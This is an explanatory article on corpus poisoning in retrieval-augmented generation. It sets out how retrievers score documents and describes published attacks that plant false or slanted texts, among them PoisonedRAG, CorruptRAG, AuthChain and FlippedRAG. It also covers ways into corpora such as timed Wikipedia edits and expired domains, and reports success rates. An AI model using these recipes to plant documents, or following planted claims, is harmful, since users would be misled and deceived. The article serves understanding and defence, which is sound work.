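# Planted documents in retrieval-augmented generation, and how they differ from inherited bias

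## How do documents in a retrieval corpus shape what a model answers?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents from a collection, called the retrieval corpus, and gives them to a language model to use in answering a question. Without these documents, the model answers from its parameters, the numbers fixed during training, so it lacks information about events after its training data ends and about a company's private files. RAG lets a developer supply this information without retraining the model, but it also gives whoever writes the documents some influence over the answers. Some writers plant documents to gain that influence. Most have never thought about it, but their biases can still affect the answers.

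Much of the public uses RAG through web search. Google tells website owners that AI Overviews, the generated summaries among its search results, and AI Mode, its conversational search, both use RAG to retrieve pages from the ordinary Search index. Fortune (2026) reported that AI Overviews had reached more than 2.5 billion users by May, and Google's chief executive said in July that AI Mode had more than one billion monthly users (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). At work, the corpus is usually internal. Microsoft says its Copilot Studio uses RAG to ground workplace assistants in uploaded files and business systems such as Salesforce. Microsoft 365 Copilot searches an index of an organisation's own data.

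### From a document to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system prepares its documents in a phase that Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, call indexing. It cuts each document into chunks, typically of 100 to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026). Neighbouring chunks often overlap, so that a passage lying across a cut stays whole in at least one of them. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, used chunks of 512 and 768 tokens with overlaps of 64 and 100. Because of the overlap, one sentence may appear in two chunks and have two chances of being retrieved.

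An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The model is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, and the system stores them in a database built to find the ones closest to a given embedding. The retriever therefore ranks chunks rather than whole documents, though most of the literature calls both "documents".

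When a question arrives, the system embeds it as well and scores every stored text against it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score as

S(Q, Tᵢ) = Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ) )

where Q is the question, Tᵢ is the i-th text in the corpus, and f_Q and f_T are the encoders that produce the embeddings (often a single model does both jobs). Sim is usually the dot product or the cosine similarity. For the dot product one multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of the two vectors:

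cos(q, t) = (q · t) / (‖q‖ ‖t‖)

Only direction matters after the division. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. If every vector already has length 1, the two measures agree.

The retriever keeps only the k highest-scoring texts, called the top-k. The number k is usually small. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses five in its ordinary set-up, and Pereira and colleagues used two, three or five in their experiments. Some retrievers don't use embeddings. Pereira and colleagues also tested BM25, a keyword formula that gives weight to rare words shared by the question and the document, and a graph retriever that follows connections between related documents. Google adds a step called query fan-out, in which the model generates several related searches from one question, so a page can reach the model through a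 query the user never typed.

Finally, the system puts the retrieved texts and the question into a prompt, and the model writes an answer. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses a prompt with an instruction to answer based on the context. *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter one, which forbids the model to use anything except the context. Neither template has a field for a passage's author or date.

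### A worked example

In this example, with invented numbers, a user asks, "Does hydroxychloroquine reduce deaths from COVID-19?" Hydroxychloroquine is a malaria drug that some doctors promoted early in the pandemic. The large randomised trials of 2020 found that it does not reduce deaths from COVID-19. Each embedding has only two numbers and a length of 1, and the retriever takes the top three documents. The question's embedding is (0.60, 0.80). The corpus holds four documents, and then somebody adds a fifth.

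| Document | Embedding | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial report: no fewer deaths | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| Health agency guideline: do not use | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 | 2 | 2 |
| Review of several trials: no benefit | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 | 3 | 4 |
| History of malaria drugs | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 | 4 | 5 |
| Added article: the drug saves lives | (0.94, 0.35) | 0.84 | – | 3 |

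The trial report's score is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.96, and the other scores are calculated the same way. The added article matches the question less well than the trial report or the guideline, but it only had to beat the review, which held third place with 0.80. The review is still in the corpus, but the model no longer receives it for this question. The model now receives two documents against the drug and one for it, instead of three against.

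A large corpus offers less protection against the added article than one might expect, because the article competes only with documents close to the question. Adding a million documents about football and tax law, all scoring below 0.80, would not change the top three. Where coverage is thin, the competition can be very weak, since a top-3 retriever returns three texts whether or not three good ones exist. In an example by Kim and colleagues, the retriever finds two useful chunks for a question about a company's revenue growth and fills the third place with the location of the head office.

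The score measures how close a text is to the question in the embedding space, not whether the text is true. A text that affirms a claim can score about as high as one that denies it, because both have the same subject and use many of the same words.

### Being retrieved and being believed

Zou and colleagues set out two conditions a planted text must meet to shape a model's answer, and both apply equally to an innocent text. Under the retrieval condition, the text must be in the top-k results for the question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the answer the text supports when that text is the only context. A text can meet one condition without the other. If it merely repeated the question, for example, it would match the question almost perfectly but support no answer.

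"Believed" describes the generation condition only loosely, and what the condition involves depends on what the document contradicts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes context-memory conflict, where a document contradicts what the model learned in training, from inter-context conflict, where the retrieved documents contradict one another.

When a document conflicts only with what a model learned in training, the model usually follows the document. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, took 450 factual questions, mostly about the makers and genres of creative works, and put one sentence asserting a wrong answer before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Even on the best-known third of the questions, four of the five models tested followed it at least 94% of the time.

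Two changes to the set-up weakened the effect. When the models gave their own answer before receiving the contradicting sentence, the rate at which they followed it fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5, and they now kept their answers more often on well-known facts than on obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence 84.6% of the time on the most obscure third of facts and 53.8% on the most famous third. Changing the wording of the task weakened the effect more. The five models followed the sentence in only 6 to 71% of cases when told to answer from their own knowledge, but nearly always when told to rely on the document. Developers commonly tell RAG models to "use only the context", with good reason, because it keeps the model from making things up. But this instruction also removes most of the model's resistance to a false document.

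In older experiments, models kept their trained answer much more often when a document contradicted it, in one case about 47% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the test passages, which had become incoherent because researchers had inserted a wrong name and left details that fitted the right one. In a later study that used fluent passages written to contradict the trained answer, models followed the passage about 96% of the time.

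All of this concerns a single document with no others competing against it, but real retrieval tends to return a mix. For *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) built a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions with about nine web passages each. When every passage shown opposed the model's initial answer, paraphrases of a single passage changed more answers than distinct passages did. Four models changed their answers on 70 to 77% of questions with paraphrases, compared with 63 to 68% with distinct passages. Where an answer did change, however, it took about two paraphrases on average, compared with roughly one and a half distinct passages. Passages near the start of the context had more influence than those near the end. Larger models were swayed less than smaller ones, though size explained only about half of the variation between the ten models in that comparison.

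These rates are well below the roughly 98% for lone assertions about film directors, probably because the material is different. The model was already trained on arguments about contested questions, and a paragraph scraped from the web is seldom as blunt as a sentence written for the test.

A human reader would consider who wrote a document as well as what it says. According to earlier work summarised in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), models given conflicting documents rely mainly on relevance to the question and largely ignore the source's credibility. Verbatim repetition from one source influences them as strongly as real agreement among several. Asking a model which passage influenced it is not a reliable check either. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B to name the passage whose removal would most change its decision, then removed the passages one at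 a time to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine passages.

### Corpus poisoning and inherited bias

Corpus poisoning means adding or altering documents in a retrieval corpus to change the system's answers. A document that an attacker adds or alters for this purpose is a planted document. On the hydroxychloroquine question, for example, the fifth document in the table would be planted if a seller of the drug wrote and published it so that AI search tools would recommend the product. Who can plant documents depends on the corpus, and ranges from anyone with a website to an employee with upload rights.

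Inherited bias is an unintended slant in a model's answers that comes from the corpus, the retriever or the model itself. Suppose a clinic builds its corpus in the spring of 2020 from whatever articles it can find, most of them small early studies favourable to hydroxychloroquine, and never updates it. Its assistant's answers will keep favouring the drug long after large trials have contradicted those studies.

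Salari and colleagues tested how a slant in retrieved documents affects a model's answers. They collected 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022, some promoting hydroxychloroquine and other unapproved treatments and some in line with official standards, and sorted them by the vocabulary patterns that distinguish one discourse from another. Four language models then answered questions with articles of one slant in the context, and their answers moved towards that slant in wording and meaning. The researchers limited the retriever to one kind of article at a time, so the experiment is good evidence that a slant passes from documents to answers, but it provides little evidence of how often a mixed corpus would produce slanted answers.

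Some of those articles came from campaigning sites, whose writers surely wanted to persuade people. But they were writing for doctors and patients, so by the definition above, their effect on a language model is inherited bias. If one of them had posted the same article hoping that a chatbot would pick it up, it would be a planted document. Its embedding, its score of 0.84 and its place in the top three would be the same, because the writer's purpose doesn't affect any number the retriever computes.

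Corpus poisoning is easy to confuse with training-data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. Training-data poisoning changes the model's weights (its parameters), so every copy of the model carries the damage. Corpus poisoning doesn't change the weights. A planted document can take effect once the system has indexed it, and deleting it from the corpus and the index restores the material the system drew on before. Corpus poisoning is also more practical against many systems. As Zou and colleagues point out, corrupting the training of a model released by Meta or Google is hard, but a RAG system built on such a model still reads from a corpus that outsiders may be able to edit.

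Prompt injection is the use of text that the model treats as an instruction. The user may type the text, or the system may fetch it in a web page or file, which is usually called indirect prompt injection. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the indirect kind requires control over resources that the model takes in at runtime. Corpus poisoning requires the same access, but the text differs. An injected document contains an instruction to give a certain answer, whereas a planted document of the kind discussed here contains a claim, such as that a trial found fewer deaths, and leaves the model to draw the conclusion. Zou and colleagues argue that instructions are easier to detect than such claims.

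The literature does not always separate planted documents that make claims from those that carry commands. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the first point at which the attacker acts, so it counts a document planted in the corpus as knowledge poisoning even when the document carries commands. That class includes 42 of the 64 attack papers in the survey. The claim-making documents are the ones that matter for a comparison with inherited bias, because a corpus without planted documents is still full of claims, many of them wrong or one-sided, but hardly ever contains commands addressed to a language model.

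## Who can plant documents, and what do they need to know?

Studies of corpus poisoning start from a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, what they can do to the corpus and how many documents they can plant. A high success rate is less alarming if the attacker must read the retriever's parameters and rewrite other people's documents than if anyone with a blog could carry out the attack.

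### Goals

Many attackers in the literature want one wrong answer to one question. In PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, the attacker chooses a target question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a target answer, such as "Tim Cook". CorruptRAG, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), and AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), have the same aim. AuthChain also handles questions that combine several facts. An attacker can promote a product in the same way, by targeting a request for a recommendation and choosing a brand as the answer.

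Other attackers want to shift an opinion. A question like "Should abortion be legal?" has no agreed answer to replace, so the attacker succeeds if the system's answer moves towards their side. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*, attempt this with one question per topic. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-FlipRAG*, want the shift to hold for everything people ask about a topic, so their attacker tries to maximise the share of answers that take the chosen side across dozens of related questions. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, restrict the attacker to passages that are accurate but one-sided. Their method uses embeddings to pick the most extreme passages, so the attacker doesn't need to know which side a passage takes, although few real campaigners would need that help.

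An attacker may also want answers to change only when a question contains a trigger word, such as a company's name. The system behaves normally the rest of the time, so routine checks are unlikely to reveal the attack. Zhang and colleagues cite one such attack, Phantom. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the planted documents appear for the target question but for fewer than 30% of harmless ones.

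PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and AuthChain require the attacker to know the target questions in advance. Attackers who don't know the exact questions have to plant documents that work for a range of related ones. Xu and colleagues classify 31 of the 64 attack papers they cover as having such open-ended targets. These include FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG, but also attempts to extract private documents.

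### Knowledge

A white-box attacker can inspect the retriever's parameters and can therefore calculate how well a text will score before planting it. Such access is plausible. Zou and colleagues point out that ChatRTX, a RAG program from NVIDIA, uses a retriever by default that anyone can download.

Black-box attackers cannot inspect the retriever, but their access otherwise varies widely. In the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, the attacker can neither read the corpus nor query the system. They put the target question at the start of the planted text so that the retriever will select it. Knowing the question's exact wording helps but isn't essential. When Zou and colleagues rephrased the questions after planting the texts, the attack success rate on one set fell only from 97% to 87%.

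The black-box attacker in FlippedRAG can query the system without limit. The attacker prompts the system to repeat the passages it has retrieved, collects enough examples to train a substitute retriever, and then uses white-box methods on the substitute. Chen and colleagues found in March 2025 that ChatGPT, with web search on, repeated passages that exactly matched the linked pages. In their experiments, the substitutes' top ten results overlapped with those of the real retrievers by 57 to 63%. Gong and colleagues also let the attacker query the system, but their method uses a publicly available ranking model instead of training a substitute. Wu and Saxena's attacker has no access to the retriever's encoder and uses a different, public encoder to choose passages.

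An attacker using CorruptRAG must also know the correct answer, because the planted text describes that answer as outdated. Zhang and colleagues say the attacker can get it by asking the system beforehand, although elsewhere their threat model rules out querying the system's language model. This inconsistency matters little, since the answer to a factual question is usually easy to look up.

### Power and budget

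| Attack | Goal | Knowledge | Power | Documents planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | Chosen answer to a known question | White-box or black-box; cannot query the system or read the corpus | Add | 5 per question |
| CorruptRAG, Zhang and colleagues | Chosen answer to a known question | Black-box; knows the correct answer | Add | 1 per question |
| AuthChain, *One Shot Dominance* | Chosen answer to a known question, including multi-step ones | Black-box; needs no queries | Add | 1 per question |
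| FlippedRAG, Chen and colleagues | Opinion on a known topic | Black-box; unlimited queries | Alter existing documents | 3 to 10 per topic |
| Topic-FlipRAG, Gong and colleagues | Opinion across many related questions | Black-box; can query the system; uses a public ranking model | Alter existing documents | 5 per topic and side |
| Epistemic Bias Injection, Wu and Saxena | Opinion on a known question, using accurate text | Black-box; cannot see the corpus or encoder | Add | 1, 5 or 10 per question |

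Wu and Saxena criticise Topic-FlipRAG for needing write access to documents already in the corpus, which most outsiders don't have. The experiment does require this access, but the requirement may matter little in practice. Topic-FlipRAG and FlippedRAG both take documents that already support the attacker's side and make them easier to retrieve. An outsider could copy such a document, alter the copy and publish it as a new page. The original would still be in the corpus, but it would hardly hinder the attack, since it supports the same side.

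In one test, PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question among 2.7 million, but only the documents close to the question matter, and some test corpora have few of those. Wu and Saxena's main corpus has 4,662 Wikipedia pages for 452 questions, or about ten per question, and their largest attack plants roughly as many. Chen and colleagues altered three to ten documents on topics that had about 30 relevant passages each. An attacker on the web would need far more than ten pages to match that share on a topic such as abortion.

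Stating the budget as a share of the corpus can mislead in the other direction. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, contaminated 3.1% of one collection and 7.4% of another. That sounds like a much larger attack than PoisonedRAG, but it came to five sentences per claim. (They planted the sentences only in the evidence used to train a fact-checking model, so the experiment is partly one of training-data poisoning.)

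Zhang and colleagues object that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the retrieved texts. They argue that planting so many takes a lot of resources and is easy to notice. They took 50 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and had GPT-4o-mini judge which of the top five texts were relevant. Most questions had fewer than three relevant texts, and only a few had four. Five planted texts could therefore push every genuine text out of the context.

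The objection is partly right. Zou and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often when the retriever returned more texts than they had planted, and very often when planted texts filled most of the five places. But a majority isn't necessary. When Zhang and colleagues limited black-box PoisonedRAG to one text per question, it produced the attacker's answer for 52 to 69% of the Natural Questions targets, depending on the model. Their count of relevant texts also weakens their argument about what the attack requires, because if most questions have at most two relevant texts in the top five, three planted ones outnumber them.

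### Ways into the corpus

All six attacks assume that the planted documents are already in the corpus. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) criticized research on training data for making the same assumption, and asked how an attacker would get poisoned material into a dataset. Their results on Wikipedia are now the standard evidence that attackers can also poison a retrieval corpus.

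Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and offers downloadable snapshots instead. At the time of the study, the English edition produced snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each one took nearly a day to make and covered the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could usually work out to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied. A false edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site.

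Carlini and colleagues estimated how often such an edit would succeed. If the attacker edits each article at a fixed interval *a* from its predicted snapshot time, the expected share of edits that enter the snapshot is

A(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) cᵢ

where N is the number of articles, pᵢ is the probability that someone reverts the edit to article i before the snapshot, and cᵢ is 1 if the edit arrives in time and 0 if it is too late. The reversion probabilities came from 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, in which about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. The researchers could only place each article's true snapshot time within a range, so they used the earliest possible time to judge lateness and the latest to judge reversion. Both choices lower the estimate. With the best value of *a*, it came to 0.065, or 6.5%.

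Zou and colleagues cite the 6.5% figure as the share of Wikipedia documents that someone could maliciously edit. For an attacker interested in a single article, the figure is more useful as the average chance, about one in fifteen, that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, and they expected limits on editing speed and IP bans to stop anyone from reaching 6.5% of all Wikipedia articles. Those limits matter much less to someone who needs only two or three articles and can try again at the next snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

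The estimate applies to a retrieval system that loads a snapshot, such as Zou and colleagues' test chatbot, which used one from December 2018. If a system reads the live page, a false edit affects it only until someone reverts the edit. In Carlini and colleagues' data, about half of reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day. These figures cover only edits that somebody noticed, and a plausible change to an article that gets little attention could last much longer.

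An attacker can also plant documents by buying expired domains, since anyone can buy a website's address and put new content there once its owner stops paying for it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that 60 dollars would buy control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large training datasets, which listed web addresses instead of storing the images. They bought some of the expired domains, served nothing harmful, and recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had used this method maliciously. A RAG system has the same weakness if it keeps a list of trusted sites and revisits them without checking who owns them now. Qazi and colleagues write that an attacker could get content into these datasets and Wikipedia snapshots for under 60 dollars, but that price applies only to the image datasets.

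Most attackers wouldn't need either trick. They can start a website, publish a false news story, or post on a forum or review site that the system indexes. Zhang and colleagues give Reddit as an example of a source that users can edit. Search engines may also rank a post on an established site higher than a page on a new domain.

Attackers can plant documents in private corpora in other ways. Zou and colleagues mention insiders, who can upload a document directly. In a shared store, insiders may include anyone who can save a file to a folder the assistant indexes. Thornton adds submissions through software interfaces and compromised data pipelines, the automated processes that copy material into the corpus. An outsider might not need to break in if the company indexes customer messages or suppliers' manuals.

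### The open web and the company corpus

It is realistic to assume that an attacker can add documents to the open web. Some of the other assumptions restrict the attacker more than necessary. PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker can't query the system, but anyone can ask an AI search tool a question and often see which pages it cites. An attacker is much less likely to have white-box access to a commercial search engine's retriever. Popular questions are easy to guess, but the searches that query fan-out generates from them are harder to predict, which favours attacks aimed at a whole topic.

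These experiments are least realistic in how easily planted texts reach the retriever. Every planted text enters the test corpus, and the retriever ranks texts by their similarity to the question. A web search engine also uses signals such as links from other sites and tries to remove spam. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often a search would return a new page on an unknown site for a popular question. For an obscure question with few competing pages, the difference may be small.

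Planting a document in a closed company corpus is harder, but an insider may know far more than a black-box attacker. They can query the assistant, read many of its sources and guess what colleagues will ask. If the company uses a public embedding model, they can also test a document on their own computer before uploading it. Altering existing documents is difficult on other people's websites, but on a shared drive it may require only ordinary editing rights. An insider can probably plant fewer documents, though, since five similar uploads under one employee's name could attract attention. One-document attacks such as CorruptRAG and AuthChain therefore suit this setting better, particularly where the company has only one or two documents on a subject.

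There is little direct evidence on company corpora. The six attacks in the table were all tested on public collections. Thornton ran a small case study with three attack scenarios on 156,777 documents from a network security company. Documents optimised for other corpora failed completely. When Thornton optimised documents with the company system's own embedding model, which is publicly available, the retriever returned them every time, in first or second place.

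## How does a planted false document change a factual answer?

A planted document can reach the top-k and still have no effect on the answer. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) planted short, near-gibberish passages and measured how often a retriever returned them. They didn't connect the retriever to a language model, so their results cover only retrieval. Later attacks borrowed from their method.

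Their attacker has white-box access and wants passages that come up for questions the attacker has never seen. The attacker starts with an ordinary 50-token passage, picks a position at random, and uses the retriever's gradient (a measure of how small changes affect its score) to estimate which other token would help most there. After 5,000 such steps the passage no longer reads as normal text. The aim is to find the passage

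a = argmax_{a′} (1/|Q|) Σ E_Q(q) · E_P(a′)

where Q is a set of sample questions, and E_Q and E_P are the encoders for questions and passages. The expression is the average dot product between the passage and the questions. One gets the same number by averaging the questions' embeddings first, so in effect the passage aims for the middle of a crowd of questions. To cover more ground, Zhong and colleagues sorted the questions into clusters and built one passage for each.

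Contriever, a retriever trained on unlabelled text, was very easy to attack. A single planted passage reached its top 20 results for 84% of unseen questions from Natural Questions, and with ten passages the figure was 98%. Fifty passages tuned on Natural Questions were also retrieved for 94% of questions about finance. Retrievers trained on matched questions and passages were much harder to attack. One passage worked on at most 2.4% of questions, and it took 500 to reach half of them. The passages almost never worked on retrievers they weren't built for, succeeding on fewer than 0.5% of questions with a close relative of Contriever and on none with the keyword formula BM25.

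In a small case study, Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a fixed sentence promoting the chemtrails conspiracy theory and tuned only the remaining text. Ten of these passages reached Contriever's top 20 for 60% of questions. The researchers concluded that a user would see the message after two or three searches. That is plausible for someone reading a list of search results, but a language model is unlikely to mention chemtrails when answering a question about football.

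### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues wanted to control the answer as well. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses M target questions and a target answer Rᵢ for each question Qᵢ, then looks for a set Γ of planted texts that maximises

(1/M) Σᵢ 𝟙[ LLM(Qᵢ ; E(Qᵢ ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

D is the clean corpus, D ∪ Γ is the corpus after planting, and E(Qᵢ ; D ∪ Γ) is the top-k results the retriever returns from it. The term 𝟙[…] equals 1 if the model gives the target answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the expression is the attack success rate.

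Solving this problem directly is impractical because the attacker usually can't see inside the language model, and even with access, calculating gradients through billions of parameters would take a lot of computing power. Zou and colleagues instead wrote each text separately and required it to meet both the retrieval condition and the generation condition. This shortcut can fail because the generation condition tests each text on its own, while the real system may show it beside genuine texts that contradict it.

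The two conditions can pull in different directions, since a convincing false story may use few of the question's words. So each planted text P has two parts,

P = S ⊕ I

where ⊕ means joining one text to another. I states the false claim, and S gets it found.

For I, the researchers had GPT-4 write a passage of about 30 words. Given the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the answer "Tim Cook", it wrote a news item saying that Cook, well known from Apple, took over as OpenAI's CEO in 2024. The researchers then asked a language model the question with only this passage as context. If the model didn't name Cook, they had GPT-4 write a new passage. This process took 1.2 to 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the dataset.

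In the black-box version, S is just the question itself. A white-box attacker starts from the question and adjusts S while leaving I alone:

S = argmax_{S′} Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I) )

Zhong and colleagues did something similar with the chemtrails sentence, keeping it fixed while they tuned the words around it. But PoisonedRAG targets one question at a time, and its fixed text answers that question.

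Zou and colleagues tested the attack on 100 closed questions (questions with one specific answer) from each of three datasets. Natural Questions came with 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia. HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, came with 5.2 million. MS-MARCO came with 8.8 million texts from web pages found through Bing. GPT-4 generated the wrong answers, and the researchers checked that they were wrong. For each question, the researchers planted five texts and the retriever returned five.

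The black-box attack made PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, give the attacker's chosen answer for 97% of the Natural Questions targets, 99% of the HotpotQA targets and 91% of the MS-MARCO targets. Across all eight models tested, which included GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, the success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Before the attack, the system with PaLM 2 had answered only 70% of the Natural Questions targets correctly, so the attack produced the chosen wrong answer more reliably than the system had produced the right one. This happened because the five planted texts stated the wrong answer outright, whereas the top five genuine texts often included some that didn't contain the right answer.

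White-box access made little difference. With PaLM 2, it produced success rates of 97%, 94% and 90%, slightly worse than the black-box version on two of the three datasets. Copying the question into the planted texts already placed most of them in the top five results, which left little room for improvement. Zou and colleagues suspect that the white-box tuning sometimes damaged the meaning of the text, and that repeating the question may itself make the model more likely to give the false answer.

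The size of the corpus hardly mattered either. When the researchers built a chatbot on 21 million passages from Wikipedia, the black-box attack succeeded on 94 to 100% of the same questions. When the Natural Questions system was asked 1,000 other questions, it retrieved a planted text for only 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed, so someone checking the system with a random sample of questions would probably not notice the attack.

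### False text without the tuning

Zou and colleagues also planted simpler texts, five per question, to see how much each part of the attack contributed. Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate with PaLM 2, followed in brackets by the share of the top five places that planted texts occupied.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
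| Gibberish tuned for retrieval | 1% (99%) | 1% (100%) | 3% (97%) |
| String tuned to force the answer | 2% (0%) | 1% (0%) | 2% (0%) |
| False passage alone | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| Injected instruction | 62% (73%) | 93% (99%) | 71% (75%) |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |

The first three rows cover texts that meet only one condition or neither. The gibberish, made with Zhong and colleagues' method, filled nearly every place among the retrieved texts but produced the target answer only 1% of the time on Natural Questions. That low rate is fairly predictable, since the gibberish never mentions the target answer. Such passages are still harmful because they push out the genuine texts, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The string tuned to force the target answer, which comes from a method for jailbreaking language models,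 was never retrieved.

The fourth row, which Zou and colleagues call the disinformation attack, is the closest in these experiments to an innocent error, where someone has written something false about a subject and a user happens to ask about it. It uses only I, the false passage, with no text added to help it get retrieved. On Natural Questions, the false passages took fewer than half of the top five places but still determined 69% of the answers.

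On HotpotQA, the false passages did as well without tuning as with it, probably because its questions name several people, places or works, and a passage that answers one will usually repeat those names. MS-MARCO's questions are mostly short web searches. There, the untuned passages took only about a third of the places in the retrieved results, and adding the question to them raised the success rate from 57% to 91%. The benefit of adding the question therefore depends a great deal on how many genuine texts are already close to it.

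The planted passages are a far from perfect stand-in for honest mistakes. GPT-4 wrote each one for a particular question and a particular wrong answer, and the researchers checked that it worked on a language model. People who are merely mistaken don't write this way, and five of them will seldom make the same mistake in slightly different ways unless they are repeating a rumour or copying one another. But copying is very common on the web, and a popular error can appear on far more than five pages. The 69% is best taken as an estimate of the effect five concise pages can have when they agree on a falsehood, whoever wrote them and for whatever reason.

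### One document against several

PoisonedRAG is much less reliable when the attacker plants only one text, which has to compete with up to four genuine ones. CorruptRAG, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, gets around this by planting a text that discredits the genuine ones. The text opens with the question, as in PoisonedRAG. It then mentions the correct answer but describes the sources that give it as outdated, and says that newer data support the false answer. This gives the model an explanation for why the genuine texts disagree.

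CorruptRAG's text imitates a legitimate correction, and models are usually right to accept a correction over older sources. For some time after a company changes its chief executive, more documents name the old one than the new one, so a model that always sided with the majority would get the name wrong. Medical guidelines and retraction notices also tell readers to disregard earlier sources. The model cannot tell from the retrieved texts alone whether the newer data that CorruptRAG's text refers to exist.

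Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of writing the planted text. The first fills in a fixed template, which takes little effort but affects only a narrow range of questions. In one example, the planted text claims that we live in the 19th century. The system gives this false answer when a user asks what century it is, but correctly says no when asked "Are we living in the 19th century?" In the second, a language model rewrites the template as a more natural passage so that the false claim can also affect answers to related questions.

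Across the same three datasets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, one CorruptRAG text produced the target answer 84 to 98% of the time, compared with 52 to 83% for one black-box PoisonedRAG text. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed roughly the same when the retriever returned 30 texts instead of five, whereas PoisonedRAG becomes less effective as the share of genuine texts grows. The number of documents for and against an answer is therefore a poor predictor of the model's output if one of them contains an instruction to discount the others.

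The same idea works on systems that organise their corpus as a graph of linked facts. *KEPo* (2026) describes an attack that plants an invented history in which the false fact replaces the true one, and links it to the genuine part of the graph. The system still finds the right region of the graph, but that region now contains the false update. Very short texts failed because they had no room for both the old fact and the new one. *DenialRAG* (2026) proposes a new single-document attack on ordinary retrieval, built around a denial of what the model learned in training.

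AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, plants a passage that covers every part of a question and appears to have authoritative backing. A language model first identifies what is being asked, the people or things named in the question, and how they are related. It then writes a passage giving the false answer, and another model checks that the passage covers all the names and relations and sends it back for revision if any are missing. Finally, the attacker adds a recent date and an endorsement attributed to a suitable institution. The genuine texts for a complicated question often contain only part of the answer each, so a passage that connects all the parts has an advantage over them.

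One AuthChain document produced the target answer 74 to 90% of the time on six models, the newest of which was a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. The averages were 87% on HotpotQA, 82% on MS-MARCO and 78% on Natural Questions. These results can't be ranked against CorruptRAG's because neither team tested the other's attack, and their figures differ even for PoisonedRAG, an attack both tested. With one PoisonedRAG text per question, GPT-4o gave the target answer on 61% of MS-MARCO questions in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and on 25% in the AuthChain experiment.

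*One Shot Dominance* examined the effect of authority more closely in a separate experiment, using 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. The researchers replaced the right answer in genuine documents with a wrong one, then made a second version with an institutional endorsement and a recent date. They mixed these with correct documents in different proportions.

| Model | Plain, half correct | Authority, half correct | Plain, three-quarters correct | Authority, three-quarters correct |
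|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38% | 72% | 8% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 41% | 55% | 17% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 56% | 3% | 46% |

The cells show the share of questions on which the model adopted the false answer, and the headings show the proportion of documents that were correct. GPT-4o rejected plain forgeries more often than the other two models did, but authoritative forgeries misled it about as often as they misled GPT-4. Plain forgeries had almost no effect once correct documents outnumbered them three to one.

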